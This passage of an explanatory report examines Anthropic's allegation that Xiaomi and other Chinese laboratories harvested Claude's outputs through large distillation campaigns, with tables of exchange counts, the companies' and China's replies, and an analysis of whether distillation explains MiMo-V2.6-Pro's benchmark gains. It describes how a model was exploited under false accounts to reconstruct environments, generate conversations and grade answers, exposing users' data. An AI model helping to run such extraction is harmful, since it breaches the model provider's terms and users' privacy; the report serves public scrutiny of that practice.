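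Anthropic writes that Xiaomi also used Claude to reconstruct the software environments users had been working in, tidy long conversations, invent both sides of new ones, and judge the quality of answers. Some sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users. Unlike Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, Xiaomi apparently did not pass off Claude's answers to customers as its own model's.

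Anthropic attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories with "high confidence" but gives figures for only five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
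| SenseTime, MiniMax | – | – |

Xiaomi's campaign was by far the smallest of the five, at about 0.2% of the total. The makers of the open-weight models that MiMo-V2.6-Pro overtook, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, allegedly collected far more from Claude. If Anthropic's figures are right, distillation from Claude does not explain Xiaomi's lead over them well.

Anthropic names MiMo-V2-Pro, the March model, but not MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and says the data was for "future models". The Decoder goes further in its headline, which ClawBeat repeats, saying that Claude helped make Xiaomi's flagship the leading open model.

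Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 22 April, according to Vals AI, around the end of the alleged campaign, so the data could have gone into that model, its successor, both or neither. If it helped both models equally, it would not explain the difference between them.

Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could replay. Most of the requests to Claude began as the free period was ending. The model did attract heavy use. RTHK (2026) reported that an early version appeared on the model-routing service OpenRouter on 11 March as Hunter Alpha, with no developer named. Xiaomi says that usage there passed one trillion tokens. But companies often promote models with free trials, so the timing is weak evidence of Xiaomi's intent.

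### Replies and objections

Xiaomi's technical report does not address the allegation. It mentions Claude models only as rivals in benchmarks and Claude Code as one of the test harnesses.

The Chinese government has rejected similar accusations, but its best-known reply came before Anthropic's report. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's commerce ministry responded the next day (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called the claims unfounded and accused the United States of double standards and trying to suppress competition, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

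Others object that distillation is normal. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, on an earlier accusation against Alibaba. Tian says that distillation is widely used and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. SenseTime was later among the seven accused laboratories. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, and had said so in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), an earlier disclosure that did not name Xiaomi. The dispute is about permission, false accounts and users' data.

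Those who accuse Anthropic of double standards also point to a copyright case against the company. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement is relevant to the fairness of Anthropic's complaint but isn't evidence about whether Xiaomi did what Anthropic describes.

A stronger reason for caution is that the public has only Anthropic's summary. Anthropic is well placed to count the requests that reach Claude, but outsiders cannot check how it traced them to Xiaomi. Anthropic knows even less about what Xiaomi did with the answers.

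### How much each account explains

Xiaomi's evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model is fairly strong, because it compares the same model before and after the run. The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar harnesses. But Xiaomi published no full-scale experiment that separates the effects of larger batches, more varied tasks and better grading. It also does not explain the larger gain on DeepSWE that came before the run.

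Distillation from Claude could have contributed to that earlier gain. Xiaomi does not say which model produced the records of agents at work used in mid-training, or the artificial examples used to train some of the teacher models for the final stage. Claude's outputs would have been useful for both. They could also have helped with reinforcement learning, for example if Xiaomi built tasks from the software environments that Claude reconstructed. Xiaomi says its own fine-tuned model graded the general office tasks during the run, so Claude was not needed for that grading.

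Xiaomi's experiment with Qwen3.5-9B shows how much distillation can achieve.

| Test | Original model | After training on MiMo's outputs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |

On three of these four tests, distillation improved the small model more than reinforcement learning did. But distillation required training the model to imitate 27.2 billion tokens. To supply that many, the 400,000 exchanges with Claude would have had to average 68,000 tokens of output each, and typical answers are far shorter. A programming session may consist of 50 exchanges, in which case the 400,000 exchanges would amount to only about 8,000 sessions.

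Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its report collected. Claude's work as a judge could also have improved a larger body of data by removing poor examples. Distillation may therefore explain part of the rise from 26 to 46, but the published evidence cannot show whether it did, or how much it contributed. To settle the question, Xiaomi would have to disclose where its mid-training and fine-tuning data came from.

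MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 46 reflects how the finished model performed on ten tests, regardless of whether its ability came from reinforcement learning, from Claude or from both. The origin matters for other judgements, such as whether Xiaomi treated its users and competitors fairly, and whether it could achieve a similar gain again without access to a rival's model.
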